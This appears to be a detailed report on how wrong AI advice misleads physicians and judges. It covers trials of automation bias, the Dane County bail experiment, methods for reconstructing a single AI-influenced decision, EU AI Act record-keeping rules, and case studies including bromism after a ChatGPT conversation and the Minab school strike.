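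The same year, Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 clinicians and found that systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. According to *From model failure to system harm*, showing clinicians image-based explanations of the advice did not significantly reduce this effect.

Newer trials use language models, and one tested whether wrong advice still misleads physicians trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports this 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73.3%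 on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for physicians with error-free recommendations, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their top diagnosis was also right less often, by an adjusted 18.3 percentage points.

These averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong answer. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the planted errors affected only those participants, their average loss was about 20 points (14 divided by 0.7), and presumably larger in the three cases with errors.

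Experience may protect physicians from bad AI advice better than AI training does. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents in Turkey 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an estimated cancer risk that was either about right or badly wrong. Junior residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a good estimate and 45.3% with a bad one. For senior residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

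The seniors evidently noticed the errors, since their median confidence in the bad estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for the juniors. But those estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, and subtler errors might have misled the seniors too. Bad advice did mislead very experienced readers in the mammography study.

The size of the planted errors and the choice of baseline are both reasons for caution. All of these studies except Jabbour and colleagues' compare wrong advice with right advice. Part of the gap in accuracy therefore comes from losing the help that right advice would have given, so these trials cannot show that physicians would have done better with no tool.

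### Following wrong advice and missing what the tool missed

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of automation-bias error. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the AI did not prompt them to.

The terms "commission" and "omission" describe how the tool misled someone, not whether that person then acted. A physician who sees a wrong low-risk estimate and orders no scan has made an error of commission, because the physician followed wrong advice. If the tool was supposed to warn of likely clots but gave no warning, and the physician took that as reassurance, the error would be one of omission.

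The trials above measure errors of commission. To measure errors of omission, researchers would need to compare physicians who know a warning system is running, but receive no warning, with physicians who have no such system. Both groups would see identical patients and screens, and would differ only in whether they believed a system was checking for clots. If the first group missed more clots, the extra misses would be errors of omission.

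### A randomized trial in a bail court

The best evidence from outside medicine comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return to court, called a signature bond, or to require a cash deposit. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal record to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. A set of rules turns these scores into a recommendation, which the judge is free to ignore.

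In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. Nobody could predict or manipulate the case numbers, so the assignment was effectively random. The interim data cover 1,891 people.

A judge can make a mistake by giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or by demanding cash from someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Researchers can observe the first mistake but not the second, because nobody can see what that person would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can see.

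Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way around the problem. Because of the random assignment, both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Each of those people either receives a signature bond, which researchers can count, or has to pay cash unnecessarily. If the first number falls by one percentage point, the second must rise by one. Researchers can therefore measure the change in unnecessary bail without knowing how much unnecessary bail there is:

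change in all mistakes = change in (signature bond, bad outcome) − change in (signature bond, good outcome)

The preliminary counts that Imai and colleagues give for missed court dates show how this works:

| | PSA withheld (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, missed court | 218 (23.12%) | 221 (23.31%) |
| Signature bond, did not miss court | 487 (51.64%) | 484 (51.05%) |
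| Cash bail | 238 (25.24%) | 243 (25.63%) |

The share of mistaken signature bonds rose by 0.19 points, and the share of correct ones fell by 0.59 points, so unnecessary bail must have risen by the same amount. In total, mistakes rose by about 0.8 points, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the data and a more precise estimator. They found no significant improvement in judges' decisions for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. But each group had fewer than 1,000 cases, so a benefit or harm of a few percentage points would be hard to detect.

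The method assumes that the PSA affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. That assumption would fail if, for example, a judge told someone about a high score and the person behaved differently because of it. The method also assumes that seeing the PSA in one case does not affect the judge's decision in the next.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judges with the algorithm on its own, which never made decisions in the trial. If a judge demanded cash where the algorithm would have recommended a signature bond, the outcome under the algorithm is unknown. They therefore calculated the range of results consistent with the data, which was narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did.

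### Advice that moves decisions without improving them

The judges agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they could not see it and 75.5% when they could. This increase of 5.6 points is small but unlikely to be chance, which suggests that the judges did not ignore the PSA.

The published counts also show that the PSA moved decisions in both directions. Among people for whom it recommended cash bail, judges imposed cash bail in 43% of cases when they did not see the recommendation and 52% when they did. Where it recommended a signature bond, seeing the recommendation lowered the rate of cash bail from 15% to 11%. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate barely changed. Someone who went to jail because they could not pay might still be right that the recommendation caused their detention.

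In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the wider research on judges and risk scores and conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often override them. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that a sentencing tool's influence declined over time, whereas one would expect it to grow if judges were gradually coming to defer to it. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in imprisonment after courts adopted such tools, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

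Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of over-reliance in this evidence. That is a fair reading of the averages, but small average effects could still hide over-reliance by particular judges or in particular kinds of case.

### Why doctors seem more suggestible than judges

Much of the contrast between medicine and the courts comes from the design of the experiments rather than from differences between the professions. In the medical trials with the largest effects, researchers planted errors and compared wrong advice with right advice. The court trial compared ordinary advice with none, and counted good and bad advice together. No one has tested how Dane County judges respond to deliberately false scores. If researchers compared ordinary advice with none for doctors, the harm from wrong advice would partly cancel the benefit from right advice, as it did for the physicians who used CORA.

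Medical studies of ordinary advice also tend to find less deference. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists used a real model that made its own errors. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the researchers counted 12 of these, about one in ten, in which a pathologist adopted the wrong prediction and accuracy suffered. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations, in which the notes of physicians who had a language model's assistance were practically indistinguishable from the notes of those who did not.

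Real differences between the fields probably remain. The PSA gives a judge little information that is not already in the criminal record, whereas a diagnostic assistant may suggest a disease the doctor had not considered. Judges also hear things the score leaves out, such as a person's job and family ties. Two judges can accept the same estimate of risk and still decide differently, because they attach different weights to public safety and to a person's freedom. The PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judges' own decisions, so some overrides may reflect different values rather than doubts about the prediction.

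The evidence from courts is also narrow. The trial covers one tool in one county, and most of the other research comes from the United States. This evidence does not show that judges would resist a language model that wrote a persuasive case for detention.

### From a rate to one decision

Suppose investigators have established that the woman's physician saw the wrong estimate and missed the clot. A switch rate does not directly give them the probability that the estimate caused the miss.

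Chanda and colleagues report 92 decisions in which CORA's answer was wrong. The physician had initially been right in 48 of them and abandoned the right answer in 17 of those, a switch rate of 35%. In the other 44, the physician was already wrong and stayed wrong. So 61 final decisions were wrong after wrong advice, and the probability that the advice made the difference in any one of them is 17/61, or 0.28.

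The switch rate describes physicians whose first answer was right. An investigator starts from a wrong decision, and many people who make wrong decisions would have made them without the AI's advice. The figure of 0.28 also assumes that, without the AI, each physician's first answer would have been final. Some of the 44 might have corrected themselves if the AI had not agreed that their answer was plausible.

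When different people see different advice, the earlier formula for the probability of necessity (the increase in wrong decisions divided by their rate after wrong advice) gives only a lower limit:

| Study and group | Baseline | Wrong at baseline | Wrong after wrong advice | Probability that the advice was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | Own first answer | 48% | 66% | 0.28 |
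| Cusacovich and colleagues | Hidden advice | 40% | 57% | At least 0.29 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, cancer cases, all residents | Right advice | 10% | 28% | At least 0.64 |
| The same, juniors only | Right advice | 8% | 52% | At least 0.85 |
| The same, seniors only | Right advice | 12% | 4% | At least 0 |

Cusacovich and colleagues use "wrong" to mean that the doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's incorrect one. Their result is also compatible with no effect, so the true lower limit could be zero.

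The two studies that did not use correct advice as the baseline give similar figures, both well below the 0.6 in the invented chest-pain example. If 0.29 applied to the woman's physician, the probability that the estimate caused her death would fall from 0.48 to about 0.23 (0.29 × 0.8). The figures for juniors are far higher when correct advice is the baseline.

### Which group the physician belongs to

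The last three rows of the table come from the same experiment. If the woman's physician resembles the average resident, the estimate probably changed the decision from what it would have been with correct advice. This is even more likely if the physician is a junior, but the experiment provides no evidence of an effect for seniors. This is the reference-class problem, in which one person belongs to many groups, each with its own rate, and statistics alone cannot determine which group to use.

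A narrower group resembles the physician more closely but contains fewer decisions. Each figure for juniors or seniors in the table is based on only 25 decisions with right advice and 25 with wrong advice. The seniors made three errors with right advice and one with wrong advice, so their apparent resistance to wrong advice could easily be luck. If investigators kept narrowing the group, for example to senior emergency physicians at the end of a night shift seeing patients who look well, they would soon have no data left.

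The sensible groups are based on factors that plausibly change how people use advice. Experience is clearly one such factor. The difficulty of checking the output may be another, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

Case difficulty probably matters too. In Cusacovich and colleagues' study, AI assistance raised diagnostic accuracy by 43.9 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 7.7 points in the easiest. These figures include both right and wrong suggestions, so they do not give a rate for wrong advice. The researchers also used the unassisted doctors' results to decide which cases were hard, which probably exaggerates the contrast. A case those doctors got wrong by bad luck would count as hard and make the assistant look better than it was.

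The effect of time pressure is unclear. A tired or hurried physician might accept advice more readily, but might also have less time to read it. Cusacovich and colleagues found that the assistant's effect on accuracy tended to be smaller when doctors had recently completed more consultations, though this too could be chance. Investigators should therefore not assume that a busy night made the estimate more influential.

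What a physician says about AI is also weak evidence of whether its advice changed their decision. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a wrong AI classification of patients influenced most physicians' treatment decisions, regardless of their attitude towards AI or how reliable they thought the system was. A physician who sincerely claims to be sceptical of AI may still have followed its advice.

Each side in a dispute can also choose the group that gives it a convenient number. A developer could cite the seniors to argue that the estimate made no difference, and a hospital could cite the juniors to argue that it did. Investigators can limit this by choosing the group before they look at the rates and by reporting how the answer changes under other reasonable choices. If the answer ranges from 0 to 0.85, the group data have not settled the case, and investigators have to rely mainly on evidence about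 this particular physician.

### From the laboratory to the ward

Even a perfectly matched group in an experiment may behave differently at work. Errors are far more frequent when researchers plant them than when they occur naturally. The advice was wrong in half of the cases for one group in the Pakistani trial and for 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' study, compared with 2.3% of predictions in the lung pathology trial. Frequent errors might make people suspicious, whereas a physician may stop checking after months of good advice, so experiments might underestimate deference at work.

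Other features of experiments also raise the rates. A participant reading a written case cannot examine the patient, and the doctors in Cusacovich and colleagues' study could not order scans or use outside reference sources. A physician on a ward can do all of these things, and a nurse or colleague may object before a wrong decision takes effect. Participants also know that no patient will suffer. Natural errors probably occur more often than planted ones with patients whom physicians would misjudge anyway.

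It is hard to say which of these influences has the greatest effect, so a laboratory rate is better evidence that a kind of output can change decisions than of how often it does so in a particular hospital. A hospital could measure its own rate by copying Cusacovich and colleagues' design. The tool would run for every patient, but the software would hide its output in a small random sample of cases where withholding it was ethically acceptable. The hospital would then know how often its physicians make the same mistakes as the tool when they have not seen its output.

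## Reconstructing one decision from records and replays

To explain what one physician did on one night, an investigator has to find out what the tool displayed, when the physician saw it, and what the physician would have done without seeing it. Good records can show the first two. The investigator has to infer the third, for example by running the case through the software again and then showing it to other physicians.

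### Records for each link

The chest-pain case would need roughly the following evidence:

| What the investigator needs to know | Best record | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| What data the tool received | A copy of the input from the moment the tool ran | Staff have since corrected the chart |
| Which software produced the output | Version, settings and threshold for "low risk" | The hospital knows only the product's name |
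| What the output was | The exact words, number and colour on the screen | The log holds a score, but the physician saw a label |
| Whether and when the physician saw it | A log of display and opening | An open chart doesn't prove that anyone read the score |
| What the physician thought beforehand | An earlier note, order or provisional diagnosis | There usually isn't one |
| What the physician decided | Timed orders and discharge papers | Staff enter decisions after making them |
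| Why the physician accepted or overrode the output | A reason typed at the time | Software may ask for a reason only when the user disagrees |
| Whether the decision changed her care and her survival | Scan and treatment records, autopsy | The missing scan leaves no image to examine |

The order of events matters most, and it is easy to get wrong because the records come from different computers. Suppose the tool's clock runs three minutes ahead of the ordering system's. If a physician opens the estimate at 22:07 and cancels a scan at 22:08, the tool will log the opening at 22:10, two minutes after the recorded cancellation. An investigator relying on these records would rule out the tool's influence, even though it may well have changed the decision.

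### Running the software again

Unlike rechallenge with a drug, a replay of the software puts no patient at risk.

Investigators first copy the logs, inputs and software, since a routine update could overwrite any of them. They run every test on the copy. They then restore the system to its state on the day of the decision, including the code that prepares the data and any settings the hospital chose. This is much easier if the developer tracked versions. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide to the European rules on logs, suggests unique identifiers for datasets and training runs so that someone can later reconstruct how the developer produced a model.

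The first run uses the original inputs unchanged. If the output matches the log, investigators can have some confidence in the restored system. If it doesn't, they have the wrong version, the wrong inputs or a system whose answers vary, and they need to find out which before continuing.

A conventional risk score should give the same number every time the case is run. Many language models generate text partly at random, so investigators have to run the case many times and count how often the error occurs. Suppose the chest-pain tool is a chatbot, and 30 of 200 runs give false reassurance. The estimated rate is 15%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. If none of the 200 runs gives false reassurance, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, so the replays don't prove that the physician received a good answer.

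Next, investigators change one component and run the case again. Suppose the estimate is low in 160 of 200 runs when the woman's earlier blood clot is missing from the input, and in 20 of 200 when it is present. Each run is a new chance event, and investigators control everything else that goes into it, so it is reasonable to assume there are no hidden factors, though this assumption was hard to believe when applied to physicians. The probability that the missing entry was necessary for the low estimate is then the share of runs that avoid a low estimate once the entry is restored, which is 180 of 200, or 0.90.

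Changing one thing at a time can miss a cause when there are two faults. Suppose the tool should call a risk "low" only below 2%, but the hospital has set the limit at 10%. The tool calculates a risk of 1% without the earlier clot and 8% with it. Restoring the clot entry alone leaves the label at "low", because 8% is under the hospital's limit. Correcting the limit alone also leaves it at "low", because 1% is under 2%. The label changes only when both are corrected. Investigators should therefore also test combinations of changes, though six suspect components give 64 combinations.

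A successful replay is strong evidence about how the input led to the output, but it provides no evidence about whether the physician read the output or gave it any weight.

Replay is hardest for systems that run on the developer's computers. The developer may have retired the model, and its successor may behave differently under the same product name. A chatbot's answer can also depend on earlier messages, the developer's hidden instructions, and web pages that have since changed. Without that context, investigators can still learn whether such a system tends to give that kind of advice, but this is evidence only of general causation.

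### Running the decision again

The second replay uses other physicians in place of the woman's own. Investigators would recruit people with similar training and experience and give them only the facts available just before the decision. A randomly chosen half would see the low estimate. Another group could see a correct estimate, if that is the relevant baseline.

The reviewers should not know the outcome, because people tend to find an event more predictable after learning that it happened, which is called hindsight bias. An expert who knows that the woman died of a clot will tend to see signs of a clot throughout her notes. Even if the outcome is hidden, a request to review a single case suggests that something went wrong, so investigators can mix the case with ordinary ones, including some in which a low estimate was right and the patient did well.

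Suppose 80 emergency physicians take part. Of the 40 who see the low estimate, 24 order no scan, compared with 12 of the 40 who don't see it. By the formula used earlier, the probability that the estimate was necessary for the missing scan is at least (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, or 0.5. But with so few physicians, the 95% confidence interval for this lower limit is about 0.15 to 0.7. Halving its width would take roughly four times as many physicians, which few investigations of a single death could manage.

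The result still has an advantage over a rate from a published experiment, because it concerns the actual patient and output. Investigators can also start from it and adjust it using evidence about the woman's own physician. If they take 0.5 as the exact value, the cancelled scan order from the earlier example would raise it to 0.8.

This replay has the same limits as other experiments with written cases. It also has a less obvious problem, because the woman's own physician wrote the notes. If the low estimate had already led the physician to believe the woman had a strained muscle, the notes may emphasize her tender chest and leave out her breathlessness. Reviewers who never see the estimate would still read notes influenced by it, so the replay would understate the estimate's effect.

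Investigators will also interview the physician, who is the only witness to the decision. But people often can't tell what influenced them, and the physician has a stake in the answer because blaming the tool may look like an excuse and denying its influence may look like good independent judgement. The interview is more useful if it takes place early and the physician describes the evening in their own words before seeing the logs. Unprompted details that match the logs deserve more weight than a general statement such as "I never rely on the score."

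### Recording an unaided judgement in advance

Much of this effort would be unnecessary if the physician had written down a view before seeing the output. Angioni and Di Bello (2026), in *Clinical artificial intelligence as a cognitive intervention*, propose collecting such views routinely. They adapt the idea of an adverse event from drug safety, but their "cognitive adverse event" is a change in how a clinician reasons. It is a measurable change in the decision process that interaction with an AI system induces or facilitates, and that makes a poor decision more likely. The output itself may be correct. They require five elements:

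1. The clinician was exposed to an AI output.
2. There is a documentable change in the decision process, compared with the clinician's earlier reasoning or a plausible baseline.
3. The change is clinically relevant.
4. The change is attributable to the interaction between the human and the AI, including the interface, the workflow and time pressure.
5. The change was reversible, or it led to a near miss, potential harm or actual harm.

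Angioni and Di Bello's example also involves chest pain. A clinician is considering reflux, anxiety and a heart problem, and a fluent AI answer concentrates on the first two. The heart problem stays on the list but no longer prompts any action, and the clinician puts off the electrocardiogram. This can happen even if nothing in the AI's answer is false. They call this diagnostic narrowing, and suggest measuring it by comparing the clinician's list of possible diagnoses before and after seeing the AI's answer.

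The second element is the most useful to an investigator because it requires documents instead of recollections. The fourth is less helpful because it restates the investigator's question of whether the change is attributable to the AI. None of the elements covers whether the patient would have been harmed anyway.

To get the documents, the software would briefly hold back its output and ask the clinician for a short answer, such as a leading diagnosis, a dangerous diagnosis to rule out, or an intended action. It would do this in risky situations and in a random sample of other cases. The clinician could skip the question immediately by giving a reason, and the question must never delay urgent care. Angioni and Di Bello also want hospitals to review risky cases in which the clinician followed the AI, because reviewing only overrides would miss misplaced trust.

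The random sample would help estimate rates but would rarely help with a single death. If the software asked physicians in 5% of cases, there would be a 95% chance that it had not asked in the woman's case. Her hospital would be sure to have a record only if chest pain counted as a risky situation, and its physicians would then have to answer the question many times a day. Answering it for 20 such patients, at 30 seconds each, would take ten minutes of a shift.

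Angioni and Di Bello acknowledge this burden and the risk that clinicians will answer mechanically. Like recording first answers in experiments, asking the question may also change the decision that follows. That could make patients safer, but the record would then be a poorer guide to how physicians behave when they aren't asked. The paper is conceptual, and its definitions, severity levels and measures have not been validated. Angioni and Di Bello present them as candidates for testing and warn against using the records to discipline staff.

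### What European law will require people to keep

The EU's AI Act sets minimum record-keeping rules for "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use.

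Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute explains that the Act doesn't specify what data other systems must record, and that the choice depends on the system's purpose and a risk assessment. A developer might therefore log every score the chest-pain tool produces without logging whether anyone opened it.

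*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs are not enough to comply with the Act where people and AI make consequential decisions together. Current logs typically record inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors. The paper proposes also recording when a person checked the system, any change in who had authority, and who made the final decision. These additions would supply several of the records investigators most often lack, although an entry showing that someone checked an output doesn't show how carefully they checked it.

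Article 19 of the AI Act requires developers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Deployers have the same duty under Article 26, which the AI Act Service Desk reproduces in *Article 26*. Both articles also call for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. Six months would be long enough for a clot that kills within days, but far too short for a tumour that a tool misses and nobody finds for two years.

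A company may have a retention policy but no logs. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, advice for smaller companies, warns that many have retention policies but can't show that these cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. Some also offer an organizational chart as evidence of human oversight, but an investigator needs the name of the person who reviewed the output.

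The EU AI Act also protects evidence after an incident. Under *Article 73*, a developer that has reported a serious incident must investigate it without delay. Paragraph 6 requires the developer to inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that may affect later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets alteration broadly, with examples that include software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and modified log files.

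The developer has to inform the authorities but doesn't need their permission, so the ban shouldn't delay an urgent repair for long. The ban also doesn't require the developer to keep a working copy of the old version, which a replay requires. And it applies to developers, so a hospital that changes its own threshold the morning after a death could spoil the evidence without breaching this rule.

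Most of these duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using an older credit-scoring tool indefinitely without the new logs.

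Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed, so the ban on alterations probably has little practical effect yet. Even once those rules apply, the ban will seldom cover a case like the woman's, because for AI that is a medical device, Article 73 limits reporting to breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. The device regulations govern reports of deaths.

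### Bromide poisoning after a chatbot conversation

Two real cases show how evidence can be strong at one link and missing at another. *His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT's health advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the first, in which a 60-year-old man arrived at a Seattle hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He soon developed hallucinations and paranoia. He had bromism, a rare illness caused by long exposure to bromide. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that he had been consuming sodium bromide he bought online.

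The link between bromide and his illness is well supported. Psychiatric Times (2025) reports that his blood tests showed raised bromine and lowered chlorine, though doctors recognized the pattern only after they learned of his long exposure.

The link between the chatbot and the bromide is weaker. The medical report, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says that he replaced table salt with bromide for three months "after consultation with ChatGPT", as quoted in 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*. That phrase establishes the order of events but not what he asked or what ChatGPT answered. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, gives its entry the suitably cautious title "ChatGPT Reportedly Suggests Sodium Bromide as Chloride Substitute".

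The exact wording of the conversation would matter a great deal. If ChatGPT recommended bromide as a seasoning, that would be strong evidence that the output led to his decision. It may instead have named bromide as a substitute for chloride in some industrial use, and he may have applied the answer to his food. Or he may have raised bromide himself and received a vague reply, which would leave open whether he would have bought the bromide anyway.

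Asking ChatGPT about chloride today would not show what it told him, because the model may have changed and the new question would lack whatever he had typed before. His account would be more plausible if many runs of the original version suggested bromide for dietary use, but only the saved conversation could confirm it.

When Live Science contacted OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, a spokesperson pointed to its terms, which say its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. This reply is relevant to who should be held responsible for the poisoning, but not to whether the output helped cause it.

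### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, an American strike hit a school in the town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, an AI-enabled military system from Palantir, recommended the school site as a target.

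Officials have offered several explanations for the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from an openly partisan newsletter, relays Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review. According to that account, outdated intelligence and satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed to the strike. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) also cites press reports of ignored warnings.

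All of these could be causes, though people treat them as rival explanations because each points to a different culprit. Maven might have recommended the site because its data were out of date, and an officer might have approved it because Maven recommended it. Investigators could test the first part with a replay. They would restore Maven as it was that morning, replace the outdated records with current ones, and check whether it still recommended the school.

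Whether reliance on AI made a difference depends on what analysts would have done without Maven. If they had worked from the same outdated records, they might well have chosen the same site, and the software would have added little except speed. If they would have spent hours on each target and looked for newer images, they might have noticed the school. Newsweek reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, so it is important to establish how much time was available to check each one.

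As with a risk score, an investigator would need to establish exposure to the warnings, including who received them, whether they arrived before the strike, and whether anyone with the power to stop it opened them. If an officer read a warning and dismissed it because Maven still listed the site, that would be an example of automation bias, whereas a warning that never left someone's inbox would suggest a failure of communication.

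The developers' replies leave these questions open. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). That could be true even if Maven contributed to the deaths, because software can work as designed on bad data. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. If Anthropic has no logs of how the military used Claude, it can neither confirm nor rule out that the model contributed.

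EconoTimes reports that David Petraeus, a retired American general, also believes a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but a human makes the final decision in every case of advisory AI.

An independent investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that on 13 July members of Congress called for the findings to be published. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek. The public therefore has officials' accounts of what went wrong, but not the target file, the date of the images or the logs needed to check those accounts.

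## What incident reports and monitoring can show

A single missed clot could be bad luck, a physician's mistake or a flaw in the tool, and the records of one case often aren't enough to tell which. If forty hospitals report missed clots, and most of the patients had earlier clots that were absent from the tool's input, coincidence is a poor explanation and investigators know what to test. Collecting cases can also reveal harms too rare to appear in a trial. But reports alone can't show whether the harm is more common than it would be without the tool, because they don't include a comparison group.

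### How a report reaches a database

In the United States, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. Clinicians and patients can also report voluntarily, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026).

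The standard names for medical devices include no codes for AI, so analysts usually find reports about AI devices by searching for individual products and manufacturers. Their counts differ as a result. Babic and colleagues found 943 reports, while *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), which covers a somewhat different set of devices, counts 489.

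The analysts then remove duplicates, since a hospital and a manufacturer may both report the same event. They also look for similar cases. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the FDA does this for drugs. Experts read a series of cases and compare them with outside information, such as how the drug works in the body. They use statistics only to supplement this reading.

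Public catalogues such as the AI Incident Database cover every field and rely heavily on press coverage. Balendran and colleagues point out that these catalogues are not designed for healthcare. They want reports of medical AI incidents to include the software version, how the system processed its data, which other systems influenced the output, and the sequence of events before the error. An investigator needs much the same information to replay an incident.

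### The reporting odds ratio

Analysts often don't know how many people have used a product, so they can't calculate how frequently it does harm. They can still check whether one kind of event makes up an unusually large share of the reports about it, a method known as disproportionality analysis. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio, or ROR. Here is an invented example for the chest-pain tool:

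| | Missed clot | Any other problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reports about the chest-pain tool | 30 | 70 |
| Reports about rival clot-risk tools | 60 | 340 |

ROR = (30/70) / (60/340) = 2.4

The odds that a report concerns a missed clot are 2.4 times as high for this tool as for its rivals. The 95% confidence interval comes from the four counts:

exp(ln 2.4 ± 1.96 × √(1/30 + 1/70 + 1/60 + 1/340)) = about 1.5 to 4.0

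Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the ratio depends on the comparison group. If the second row covered all medical software, the ratio would be far higher simply because the row would include products that don't look for lung clots, such as skin-cancer apps, and so can't miss them.

A high ratio doesn't mean that the tool misses more clots than its rivals. Suppose physicians used the chest-pain tool for one million patients and the rival tools for another million, and hospitals reported 30 missed clots for the chest-pain tool and 60 for the rivals. The ratio could still be high if the chest-pain tool received few other complaints, perhaps because it seldom crashes.

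Underreporting doesn't distort the ratio if hospitals report the same share of each kind of event for every product, such as one missed clot in 50 and one crash in five. The ratio changes when reporting increases for one kind of event with one product, as often happens after publicity. Suppose a newspaper covers the woman's death, and hospitals then report 20 older missed clots that they hadn't connected with the tool. The ratio rises from 2.4 to 4.0, although the tool hasn't changed.

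Ball and colleagues write that a database's statistics alone rarely establish a cause, partly because of underreporting, the lack of accurate figures on use and the absence of controls. With advisory AI, a report that a physician used the tool and missed a clot also doesn't show that the output changed the physician's decision. A high ratio is a good reason to suspect and investigate general causation, but a low one doesn't rule it out.

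### AI devices in the American database

Most AI medical devices have no reports. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched MAUDE and safety notices from the regulators of 18 European countries for 903 devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. They found nothing for 826 of them (91%).

Those 826 devices were not necessarily safe. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices (a recall can mean correcting a product as well as removing it). Of those 43, 22 had no matching report or notice, so a search of these sources would have turned up no warning for about half of the recalled devices.

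Ren and colleagues found that, among 43 recalled devices, the most common kind of reported problem was with how people used the device. Such problems were reported for 12 devices, compared with 11 for software operation and 10 for incorrect or unexpected output. After adjustment for other factors, devices with use problems were about three times as likely to be recalled at any given time, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.97 to 10.71.

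Babic and colleagues' 943 reports, from 2010 to 2023, are concentrated in very few products. A system for identifying microbes accounts for 319 and a blood-glucose monitor for 275. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but in their own breakdown the four most-reported product types account for only 776, or 82%. At either percentage, the reports are too concentrated to show much about AI devices in general. They also don't show that the top two products are unusually bad, because their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

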